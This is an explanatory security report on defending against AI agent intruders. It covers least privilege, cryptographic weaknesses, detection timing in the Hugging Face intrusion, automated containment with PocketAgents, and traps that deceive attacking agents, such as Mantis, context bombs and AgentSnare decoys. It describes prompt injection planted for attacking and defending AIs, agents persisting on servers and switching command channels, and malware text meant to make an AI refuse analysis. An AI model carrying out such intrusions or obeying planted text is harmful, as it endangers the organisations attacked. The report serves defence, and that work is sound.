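A system can also lack a barrier that its owner believes it has. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers. The researchers might have expected from reading the code that a standard protection would block the attack. They learned that the protection didn't cover the flawed code only because the model built a working exploit.

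### Limiting what a stolen account can do

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its job requires. The system checks every request against a list and rejects whatever is not on it, so an agent with a stolen account gains nothing by repeating a rejected request. This works only if the list is correct and no permitted action leads to further permissions. An account that can edit a scheduled task, for example, can do whatever that task is allowed to do. Permissions also tend to accumulate because nobody removes the old ones when people change jobs.

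Phishing-resistant login keys protect people's accounts. The key is a small device, or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop, and it contains a secret that it never sends. When someone logs in, the website sends a random number, and the key signs it together with the website's address. A signature made on a fake site contains the fake site's address, so the real site rejects it. Even a convincing message therefore cannot trick an employee into handing over a reusable login.

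The keys fail when the attacker can get around the login. An intruder on an employee's laptop may be able to copy the token that keeps a browser logged in, and a support desk may reset the account for a caller who claims to have lost the key. The website's own software can also have flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found some in web applications that let an attacker log in without the password or the second login code.

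Programs cannot press a button on a login key, so they usually hold a credential of their own. If that credential expires after, for example, an hour, old copies become useless, including copies left in public files like the ones the agents used against Hugging Face. Expiry helps less once an intruder has a fresh credential, because an agent making two requests a second can make 7,200 in an hour. If the agent controls the machine that receives the replacements, it also gets each new credential.

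### Limiting where an intruder can go

Network separation divides an organisation's machines into groups and blocks connections between groups that have no reason to communicate. An agent on a reception computer cannot attack a payroll server it has no route to, even if the server has an exploitable flaw. The weak points are machines that more than one group can reach. OpenAI's test agents got onto the internet through such a server.

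Cloud providers also use virtual machines to separate customers who share a physical computer. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one program that runs virtual machines. The flaw let a virtual machine write into the host computer's memory. Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working exploit, but the flaw shows that this separation depends on the software that enforces it.

A firewall can also restrict outgoing traffic, so that a server can contact only the addresses on a short list. This makes it harder for an intruder to send out stolen data or fetch new instructions. The control fails if an approved address can pass messages on. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used a public dataset on the company's own site for this. An attacker could also open an account on an approved file-sharing service and use it the same way.

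### Protecting against irreversible harm

Some actions are so damaging that one account should never be able to carry them out. With second-person approval, the system will not delete a database or change a supplier's bank details until someone else confirms the action from a separate account. An agent with one stolen account then needs a second account or has to persuade a person to confirm the action.

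This rule is more likely to fail through persuasion. An agent can write a plausible reason for every request and send the requests when the approver is busy. The approval screen should show the action itself, such as the new account number, not only the requester's description. The rule also gives no protection if an administrator account can switch it off without approval.

An offline backup is a copy of the data on equipment disconnected from the network, so no command can reach it, whatever permissions the intruder has gained. It lets the company recover from deletion or from ransomware, which encrypts data so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock it. It does not protect against theft. A company that makes a copy once a week can lose up to a week of work. An intruder who arrived before the last copy may have left altered files in it, so it helps to keep several older copies. Backups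 also fail when nobody has practised restoring them.

### One stolen credential in a small company

Suppose a company with 40 employees uses a small program to email invoices every night. The program needs to read orders and customers' addresses and send email. It has its own credential for the company's cloud account, and an agent has stolen that credential.

The broad credential gives the program administrator rights because that was the quickest way to make it work. The narrow one allows only the three things the program needs, works only from the invoice server and expires after an hour.

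| What the agent tries | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Use an old copy of the credential from elsewhere | Works | Fails |
| Read orders and addresses | Works | Works from the invoice server |
| Read all other company data | Works | Fails |
| Open the store of other passwords | Works | Fails |
| Create a new administrator account | Works | Fails |
| Delete the online backups | Works | Fails |
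| Send email in the company's name | Works | Works from the invoice server |

If the stolen credential has broad permissions, the agent needs no exploit, because the system allows every step. Once the agent has created its own administrator account, cancelling the credential no longer locks it out. It can copy the customer records, delete the online backups and encrypt everything else. The company's best hope of recovery is then an offline backup.

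With narrow permissions, an agent that finds the credential in an old file cannot use it without first taking over the invoice server. From there it can read orders and addresses, but it cannot reach anything else, however many times it tries, unless it finds a flaw in the cloud provider's checks or another route.

The agent could still send every customer a false invoice with the attacker's bank details. Least privilege cannot prevent this, since sending invoices is the program's job. The company could have the mail service insert the bank details from a template that nobody can change without a second person's approval. It could also let the program email only existing customers, so that the agent could not simply email the order list to its operator.

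### Barriers that depend on mathematics

Login keys, encrypted connections and signed software updates depend on cryptography. In RSA, one widely used method, the public key includes a number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Nobody has proved that finding them must be hard. People trust RSA because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed, and a good enough shortcut would let an attacker break it with a feasible amount of computation.

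AI has begun to make old, short RSA keys cheaper to break. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September 2026. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to forge signatures for 1024-bit keys and another to factor the keys, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

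The advance in attacking 1024-bit RSA keys was modest. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the computation needed fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries. If those queries have to go to the system that holds the key, sending a thousand a second would take about 46 days, and a limit on requests could stop the attack. Organisations that still use 1024-bit keys should replace them anyway, since attacks rarely get harder to carry out.

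On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users will have to switch to different cryptographic methods rather than install a bug fix. The companies have not published details but see no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement, the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting government communications, and two other US agencies also found no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

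The recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The new US standards use different mathematics from the older methods, which the December weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet.

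The replacements also rest on assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no live system was affected. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic later published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards. Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's systems but had less long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on being able to change methods quickly rather than on trusting any one of them. An organisation can change quickly only if it knows where it uses each method.

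Timing matters most for data that must stay secret for years. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If someone breaks an encryption method in 2030, they can read messages copied in 2026, and upgrading the encryption after the messages were copied won't protect those copies. Login signatures don't carry this risk, because breaking a signature method in 2030 doesn't let anyone log in during 2026.

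For most attackers, mistakes in cryptography software are probably an easier target than the mathematics behind it. Mythos Preview found programming errors in widely used cryptography libraries, including some that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. Unlike a mathematical weakness, these errors go away when users install a fix.

### Official advice and why organisations do not follow it

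The official advice in 2026 consists largely of familiar measures. Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement of 22 June, carries the signatures of agency heads from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including Richard Horne of the UK's NCSC. It asks leaders to do five things:

- Disconnect or isolate systems that do not need to be exposed.
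- Install security fixes faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
- Limit access to critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
- Test plans for responding to a breach, on the assumption that breaches will happen.

The agencies acknowledge that none of this is new, but add that having controls is not enough and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident. The UK government gave similar advice in an open letter that April. According to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, businesses should take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against any others, including Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. This is sensible, because a missing permission blocks a person and an agent alike. Organisations should still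 check which of their existing measures only slow an attacker down.

Many organisations know these measures and have not applied them, partly because the work and disruption start immediately, while the benefit is invisible until an attack. Someone has to find out which permissions each program uses, and a mistake can stop invoices going out. Approvals delay urgent work. Someone also has to disconnect the offline backups and rehearse a recovery. According to a post on the newsletter profserious, hardware login keys are "irritating and comforting in equal measure", but no longer sufficient.

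New purchases can add to the equipment that owners cannot easily update. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

The Five Eyes agencies blame the delay on leadership as much as on technology. They want boards to give security staff authority and money, and to reconsider old compromises between safety and convenience. A small company could begin with login keys for its few administrator accounts and an offline backup that it has practised restoring. Neither requires redesigning the network, and together they make it much harder for an attacker with one stolen password to put the company out of business.

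## Can defenders detect and stop an intruder that works at machine speed?

Defenders can often detect an AI intruder early, because agents explore widely and tend to touch decoys, but stopping one in time is harder. In cloud tests, agents took about 14 minutes to gain control of an account, and the first alert typically came 8 minutes before they did anything critical. A team that needs a person for every step of its response will often be too late, so software has to take the first step.

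### How long defenders have

Defenders respond to an intrusion in three stages. Detection ends when an alert reaches someone who can act on it. During judgement, defenders work out whether the alert is real and what the intruder has reached. During containment, they cut off the intruder's access, for example by disabling an account or disconnecting a machine. The response succeeds if the three stages together take less time than the intruder needs to do serious harm.

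Tracebit, which sells canaries, has measured how much warning they give. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) describes 951 runs in which ten leading models attacked a test account on Amazon's cloud service. The agents started with few permissions and took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, the agent touched a canary before its first critical action, and the median warning was 8 minutes.

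If an engineer takes 5 minutes to see the alert, 10 to judge it and 5 to disable the stolen login, the response takes 20 minutes. Halving every stage would still take 10, which is longer than the median of 8 minutes that the warnings left. If software disables the login within a minute and the engineer reviews the decision afterwards, the engineer's judgement no longer delays the response. However, half the warnings left less than 8 minutes.

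These figures come from an artificial setting. The agents began with a working login, so the times leave out the break-in. The test account in Tracebit's follow-up study, *Context Bombs* (2026), had about 300 resources and deliberate mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. A real account might offer fewer routes, or more places to search. Tracebit also describes its main result, 14 minutes, in two ways. Brucato calls it the time to gain administrator rights, while Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, calls it the time the top models took to reach a critical action.

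Tracebit also has a large stake in the answer because it sells the canaries it tested. When it announced the study, it called AI agents that carry out attacks an "existential threat" to the company. In October it argued that capable attackers will keep falling for decoys, but conceded "We're naturally biased". None of this makes the measurements wrong, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another study from Tracebit.

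Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) suggests that intruders may already need less than 8 minutes. It reports that 41 of 71 runs reached an objective within five minutes when the account had only ordinary canaries. The objectives included reading protected data, running code and gaining privileges, so some were easier than gaining the administrator rights in the first study. Tracebit also treats the five-minute figure as exploratory.

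Known intrusions into real organisations have taken longer. The security company Sysdig recorded one on 10 May 2026 in which an agent seems to have done all the work after the initial break-in. The intrusion went from exploiting a flaw in the Marimo programming tool to stealing a database in under an hour, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. The Hugging Face intrusion in July took 4 hours and 53 minutes to go from the first foothold to full control of servers, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

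| Attack | Start and end of the measurement | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebit's test account | Few permissions to administrator rights | 14 minutes on average |
| Marimo intrusion, May 2026 | Exploiting the flaw to stealing a database | Under an hour |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | First foothold to full control of servers | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Running code on one server to administrator rights on several clusters | Under 13 hours |

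A team that needed an hour from the first foothold to contain an intruder would have been far too late in the average test run and probably too late in the Marimo case. At Hugging Face, it would have had hours to spare. Human response is therefore still worth improving, although later agents will probably need less time.

### What gives an agent away

Agents tend to do far more than a person would in the same time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds. Agents also list everything they can reach, as Tracebit observes, whereas a careful human intruder might pause at something that looks too convenient. When an attempt fails, agents try again or go back to an earlier lead.

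All this activity can also hide the actions that matter. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, reports that only 56 of the roughly 17,600 actions (about 0.3%) copied data out. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, says it had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agent kept trying new paths.

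A careful operator could hide many of these traces, usually at some cost to the attack.

| Trace | How an operator could hide it | What hiding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Make fewer attempts, or spread them over many accounts and addresses | Fewer chances of success, or more accounts to obtain |
| Regular, very fast timing | Add irregular pauses and work during office hours | Speed |
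| Listing everything in reach | Restrict the agent to a few likely places | It may miss the way in |
| Repeated failures | Give up after a few attempts | Less benefit from persistence |
| Touching a canary | Check each item for signs that it is a decoy | Time, and the check can be wrong |

An operator can hide signs of machine speed by slowing the agent down, but this gives defenders more time, so those signs are still worth watching for. Spreading the work over many addresses hinders the operator less. The agent in the Marimo intrusion used 11 addresses, and the Hugging Face agents sent their commands through ordinary public websites, which a filter for suspicious addresses would have let through.

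Canaries are the hardest of these traces to avoid, because the intruder has to look at things to find out what is useful. In Tracebit's July tests, where the account contained a decoy password, no agent completed a route of attack without setting off an alert. But Tracebit warns that AI can quickly pick out canaries that do not match their surroundings or that nobody has opened for six months. In October it also reported that more capable models were harder to deceive. Owners therefore have to keep canaries looking as if someone uses them.

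A defender may also want to know whether the intruder is an AI, since that affects how fast it is likely to move. A honeypot can provide a clue by displaying a simple question and timing the reply. A fixed script will not answer and a person will need several seconds to read and type, but an agent may answer almost at once. This is weak evidence, because an operator can tell the agent to ignore such questions or wait before answering. The defender should not wait to find out before responding to the alert. As Tracebit notes, nobody is authorised to touch a resource that has no legitimate use, so the alert means the same thing whoever set it off.

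### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face was already using AI to look for intruders in July. Its security tools record events across its systems, and a language model separates real signals from the daily noise. Hugging Face credits this process with uncovering the attack, because the signals pointed to a break-in when the system combined them.

However, people did not respond immediately. According to Hatagale, who draws on Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the system connected the signals but did not raise the severity of the alert, so it never paged the staff on call. noze, reading the same timeline, says the signals were never connected while the attack was running. Hugging Face's earlier statement fits Hatagale's account better. In both accounts the severity stayed too low, which is a fault in an ordinary alert setting and has little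 to do with the quality of the AI.

The delay mattered because the attack advanced quickly on a Saturday. By noze's account, the agents took full control of a server at 19:53 UTC on 11 July and gained administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43. A responder paged at 19:53 would have had almost three hours to keep the agents from gaining those rights. The security team cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day. Hatagale estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems.

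Containment had to be broad because the agents had set up programs on eleven servers that restarted themselves, so deleting one would have achieved little. If one command channel was closed, the agents could switch to another among more than a hundred single-use web addresses, text-sharing sites and public datasets. Hugging Face removed the access that all of these depended on by cutting the network connection, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. When OpenAI asked a week later for help cancelling stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

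Hugging Face also used AI to investigate the attack. Its agents analysed the full log and reconstructed events in hours, where people would usually have needed days. They ran on an open-weight model after hosted models refused some of the work. The intruder had compressed and scrambled much of its traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out how to unscramble the traffic. Replacing only the credentials from the first search would have left most of the stolen ones usable.

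Afterwards Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also tightened the rules on which programs may run in its clusters. According to noze, it stopped programs there from reaching the service that issues a server's credentials, which the agents had used to pose as a server.

Hatagale suggests a way to test such changes. A defender can replay the recorded attack in a safe copy of its systems and note which action first sets off an alert. An alert at action 200 leaves far more time to respond than one at action 11,000. The defender should also check that the same rule sets off no alerts during an ordinary working day. The replay shows only how the defences would handle this one attack, and a different agent might leave different traces.

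### Letting software respond first

Automatic containment saves the minutes that people spend judging an alert, but it acts on false alerts as quickly as on real ones. Suppose a company records 100,000 harmless events a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, producing 100 false alerts. If an intruder adds ten malicious events and the detector catches them all, only 10 of that day's 110 alerts are real. Blocking something after every alert would disrupt harmless activity 100 times a day, which could do the company more harm than an intruder would.

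AI could reduce the false alarms by judging each one, but early results were poor. In April 2026 the security company Simbian asked 11 leading models to find the attacks recorded in realistic security logs. Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that none passed. Newer models may do better. The AI at Hugging Face also seems to have had an easier task, because other security tools had already picked out many of the signals it sorted.

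Canaries are a better trigger for automatic action because almost nobody has a reason to touch them. The main exception may be the company's own AI agents, which also explore widely. Tracebit says approved agents set off canaries by accident, and it offers settings for instructing those agents to avoid them. The company needs to protect these settings, because an intruder who read them might learn which resources are decoys.

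The company also has to decide beforehand what the software may do. Disabling one employee's login for half an hour is easy to reverse, and a mistake annoys one person. Disconnecting the main database could stop the whole business. Even disabling a single login can have wide effects. If a program uses that login to send invoices, the invoices stop. It makes sense to automate the small, reversible steps and have the system page a person at the same time to decide on the large ones.

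### PocketAgents

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested automatic containment of attacks, from alert to block. When a sensor raises an alert, a language model investigates by running a limited number of searches on the security logs. The model cannot change anything itself. It must report, in a fixed format, whether there is an attack and what to block. Ordinary software then checks that the report is complete and that the requested action is on an approved list. In these tests, the only action on the list was blocking a network address.

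The tests used a small simulated company network and an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. The intruder scanned the network, moved between machines and copied files out. One version of the defending agent looked for the connection through which the attacker sent commands, and the other looked for data theft. Each version ran three times with each of three models, making 18 trials.

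In 13 trials the system blocked the attacker, which never got beyond the first machine and stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. Four of these failures happened because the model did not submit a valid final report. In the fifth, the model submitted a valid report with the incorrect finding that there was no confirmed attack.

| Model | Trials that contained the attack | Invalid reports | Wrongly took no action |
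|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1 |

The successful blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions. That would fit easily within an 8-minute warning, but it doesn't include the time the sensor took to raise the alert. The models were fairly old, and the best of them made no mistakes, so current models would probably submit fewer invalid reports.

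The strict format can let an attack through. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the software did nothing and the attack went ahead. Accepting an earlier report would have avoided this, but it could also have led the system to block something based on a conclusion the model had since abandoned.

Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 trials with six models, but half never started because the companies hosting three of the models rejected the requests. Two of the model names no longer worked, and the third model did not accept one of the settings. The study reasonably excluded these runs because it was about how well the agents make decisions. But in a real company, an outdated model name would have meant no automatic defence during an attack, so defenders need to test the connection regularly and have a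 simpler rule to fall back on.

The approach also depended on the attacker using a single fixed address to send commands, so blocking that address ended the attack. Blocking one address would not have ended the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents had many others to switch to. The trials repeated the same attack each time, so they provide little evidence about an intruder that changes its plans after a block, as the AI attacker in *ZERO-APT* did. Disabling the stolen account or isolating the machine would be more robust, but PocketAgents has not been tested with either.

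The trials also didn't include any days without an attack, so nobody knows how often the system would block something harmless. In one trial, the address sending the attacker's commands also received the company's own monitoring data through a different port, which is a numbered channel on the same machine. The model blocked only the malicious port. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring as well.

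### Attacks on the defender's AI

An intruder who knows that a company automatically blocks suspicious machines can try to get the company's own machines blocked. If the intruder produces obvious signs of an attack from the server that handles staff logins, the system may disconnect that server and lock out everybody, including the people who would respond. The company can guard against this by listing shared systems that only a person may disconnect, and by making automatic blocks expire. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that PocketAgents does not yet support either precaution.

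The intruder can also plant instructions for a defending AI, which has to read file names, log entries and programs that the intruder may have written. This is prompt injection with the roles reversed. Cox mentions malware, reported by the security company Check Point in 2025, in which the attackers had included text to tell any AI inspecting the program that it was harmless. Another security company, Socket, found text in malicious software packages that was meant to make an AI refuse to examine them.

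PocketAgents limits what such text could achieve, since even a fooled model can request only approved actions. But before acting, the software does not yet check that the target appears in the logs the model has read. Barbieri and colleagues checked this after the trials and found that every block had hit the attacker's address, but they did not test planted instructions. The approved list also does not help if the text persuades the model that nothing is wrong. A company can reduce that risk by not allowing the AI to dismiss certain alerts, such as one from a touched canary.

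An attacker may be able to get past a defending AI by slowing it down, without having to fool it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that crafted data could draw guardrail models into long reasoning, so that they produced 13 to 63 times as much text as normal. The study tested models that check the actions of other AI agents, not systems that look for intruders. But a defending AI that reasons about whatever an intruder leaves in the logs could have the same weakness, and a delay of a few minutes might give the intruder enough time to succeed.

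A time limit stops the reasoning but leaves the system without a verdict. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the system then allows the action, the attacker gets through, and if it blocks the action, the attacker can use the limit to shut out legitimate users. The right choice depends on what the alert concerns. If someone has just used a decoy password, wrongly disabling the account that opened it usually does less harm than wrongly leaving it active. If the alert concerns the company's payment system, it is usually better to keep payments running and wake someone up.

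## Can the attacking AI be deceived or turned against its task?

Defenders can often deceive an attacking agent, because it has to read their systems to decide what to do next. In tests in October 2026, the share of attacks that achieved anything fell from 99% to 19% when the systems contained planted decoys and false documents. But the hardest model to deceive still succeeded in eight runs out of ten, and defenders cannot choose which model attacks them.

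### Why an agent's surroundings influence it

The operator writes the agent's instructions but not the files on the target's systems. When the agent opens a file, the harness passes its contents to the model, so a defender can change what the model reads by editing the file.

Attacking agents are open to prompt injection, so some will follow instructions that a defender has planted. Even a model that ignores these instructions has to use what it finds as evidence. For example, an agent looking for a password usually cannot tell a real one from a fake without trying it.

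| What the defender plants | What the trap exploits | Does the agent need guardrails? |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a subject the model or its provider refuses to handle | Refusals and filters | Yes |
| Text that poses as an instruction | The model's tendency to follow instructions | No |
| A fake server, file or password | Curiosity | No |
| A false report about which targets are real | Trust | No |
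| A task that is very slow or never ends | Persistence | No |

Curiosity, trust and persistence are shorthand here for an agent's tendency to explore widely, act on what it reads and keep working on a problem. An operator wants an attacking agent to do all three, so these behaviors are harder for the operator to give up than guardrails.

### Mantis

Researchers began using prompt injection against attacking agents in late 2024. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes one of the first such systems, Mantis, which is designed for a defender who does not know the real system's flaws or which model is attacking it.

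Mantis runs decoy services next to the real ones, mainly a file server that lets anyone log in and a login page with an obvious flaw. Only after an agent breaks into a decoy does Mantis hide an instruction in the decoy's reply, where a program will read it but a person looking at the screen won't see it. Because Mantis waits for a break-in, it is unlikely to target an innocent visitor. Pasquini and colleagues also found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress, especially if the planted text seemed to continue the attack.

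In its passive mode, Mantis sends the agent into an endless fake file system. The folders have names that suggest valuable data, and each one contains more folders. Mantis can list thousands of them at a time, which gives the model more text to read and raises the operator's bill. None of the tested agents turned back, though a person would soon see that the search was pointless. In its active mode, Mantis gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent runs on.

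The tests used three open-source agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three very easy practice machines. Without Mantis, the agents broke in six to ten times out of ten. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis stalled the agent or took over its machine in about 95%. The easy machines made this a demanding test of Mantis, because an agent could quickly find the real flaw and ignore the decoy. Mantis usually failed when the agent could not break into the decoy and moved on to a real service.

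Newer models are much harder to fool this way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, planted 13 fixed traps, including some of the kind Mantis uses, around 15 web applications with known flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 each had three attempts at every application. They exploited 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application, the same number as without the traps. The agents ignored six of the traps as irrelevant to what they were looking for, gave up on five after one or two checks, and passed over the other two because they already had an attack that worked. Mantis's 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against a current model.

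### Traps that set off guardrails

In July 2026 Tracebit tried a different kind of planted text, a "context bomb", which is a short passage on a subject that the model or its provider refuses to handle. Tracebit stored it as the value of a decoy password. Cox reports 152 runs in which five models attacked Tracebit's test cloud account, some with the context bomb and some without.

| Model | Result measured | Without the trap | With the trap |
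|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gained administrator rights | 93% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Gained administrator rights | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed any route of attack | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Completed any route of attack | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Completed any route of attack | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Gained administrator rights | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Completed any route of attack | 91% | 15% |

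The subject that worked depended on the model. Text about dangerous biology stopped the two American models, while the Chinese models reacted to topics that are politically sensitive in China. Tracebit largely avoided text about hacking, because an agent that had reached the decoy was already willing to hack. Many passages that stopped a model in a short conversation failed during an attack, when the model had already read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit discarded most of its candidate passages for this reason.

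The test conditions probably made the trap more likely to work. Tracebit told the agents to explore the whole account, so they were likely to find the decoy. An agent looking for one particular database might never open it. The account without the trap had no decoys, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the text from the effect of having a decoy.

Some of the refusals may also have come from the provider. Tracebit used the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and its illustration of a DeepSeek run shows the provider's filter ending the session. An operator who ran the same weights privately would not have that filter.

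Schneier's objection that such traps need guardrails also applied, because Tracebit had not yet tested any model without them. In September it tested the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B and versions of it modified not to refuse requests. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a new trap that stopped both the original and the modified versions without relying on a refusal.

The altered versions were also worse attackers. Across 82 attacks in total, they gained administrator rights in 2.3% of their runs, compared with 20.5% for the original. If the runs were split about evenly, that is roughly one success against eight. Removing the refusals seems to have damaged other abilities, but this is a small result from one model, and a skilled operator might remove them with less damage.

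Schneier's objection therefore applies only to traps that depend on the model refusing. Even those may be worth planting, because they take little effort and some attackers do use hosted models.

### False leads and false warnings

Tracebit's October study tested nine techniques that rely on what agents do when nothing makes them refuse. It tested them separately and together against seven models, in 773 runs. The baseline account already contained ordinary canaries. One technique left encrypted material that the agent could spend a long time trying to crack, and another offered a slow password recovery service that needed repeated attempts. A third was meant to get the agent to describe its access and intentions. Each combination of model and set-up had about ten runs, each limited to two hours.

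Agents reached at least one objective, such as reading protected data or gaining privileges, in 70 of 71 runs without the nine techniques and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine. The average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23.

Some of the largest effects came from a single false document, a fake security test report that described the account's real targets as canaries. Without it, four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs. With the report alone, they did so in 2 of 40. Tracebit found that some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. The fake report becomes more useful as attackers become more wary of canaries.

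Other techniques delayed agents without stopping them. The encrypted material raised GLM-5.3's average time to the first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the agent still reached an objective in all ten runs. Such a delay helps if a canary has already alerted someone who can shut the agent out. No agent reached an objective in the first five minutes of the runs with all nine techniques.

The effect varied between models. With all nine techniques in place, the four models that had believed the report reached no objective in 40 runs. GLM-5.3 reached an objective in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Opus in 3 of 10. Astra, a model from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation whose exact version Tracebit does not give, did so in 8 of 10. However, its runs took an average of 81 minutes instead of 9, and it achieved fewer than half as many objectives. This fits Tracebit's finding that more capable models are harder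 to deceive. That is one of the study's more believable findings because it is against the company's commercial interest.

For the six models with complete records, the attacker's spending per objective rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10. This increase matters less than it looks, because a criminal hoping for a ransom can easily afford $31. Tracebit itself considers it more important to keep agents away from their objectives than to waste the attacker's money.

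Several features of the study affect how far to trust it. Tracebit designed both the traps and the account they protected, and it is adding the techniques to its products. Some slow attacks may have failed only because of the two-hour limit, although a defender who receives an alert ought to respond within that time. Tracebit also excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the provider or a technical fault. This is the right choice for a defender facing a hostile operator, because counting refusals as successful defence would have overstated the protection against a model that never refuses.

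### Decoys that respond to the agent

AgentSnare builds its decoy while the attacking agent explores. Because of this, it did much better in tests than fixed traps, which had no effect. If the agent opens a settings file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has done so far. Ordinary software records everything the agent has seen, so the file looks the same on a second visit and any password in it works where it should.

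With AgentSnare running, the four models exploited none of the 60 combinations, compared with 29 without it. Agents submitted proof of success 724 times, and 648 of those submissions (89.5%) relied on evidence from the decoy. The defender's language model is small enough to run on one graphics processor, so defending against each attack costs little.

Agents could always reach the real application and kept sending it some of their requests, so the protection lasted only while the decoy kept most of their attention. A similar system was much less successful. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a responsive decoy next to a real web page with a serious flaw, and the attackers' success rate fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The real flaw was easy for these agents to find, so the decoy had little time to distract them.

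It is safer to cut off the agent's access to the real system once it has revealed itself. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had an AI read an application's source code before any attack and plan decoys for it. If a visitor opened a decoy, used a fake password or attacked a part of the application that the AI had marked as risky, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy, so a working exploit would break into the copy instead of the real application.

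Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, the open-source harness that attackers have used against government bodies, compromised 20 of the 40 without the defence and none with it, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 applications that were not used to design the defence, ARTEX compromised 15 without it and none with it. The router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests.

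ARTEX's attack worked on the copy in about half of the defended runs. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, which would have given its operator false information. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret, but the router still protected most of the applications from its attacks. An agent that recognises the deception after the switch is still connected to the copy.

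The system is weakest before the router identifies the attacker, because requests still reach the real application until then. Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that blocked the visitor at the same moment, so the copy may add little protection beyond early detection, though it does give the defender a chance to watch the attack.

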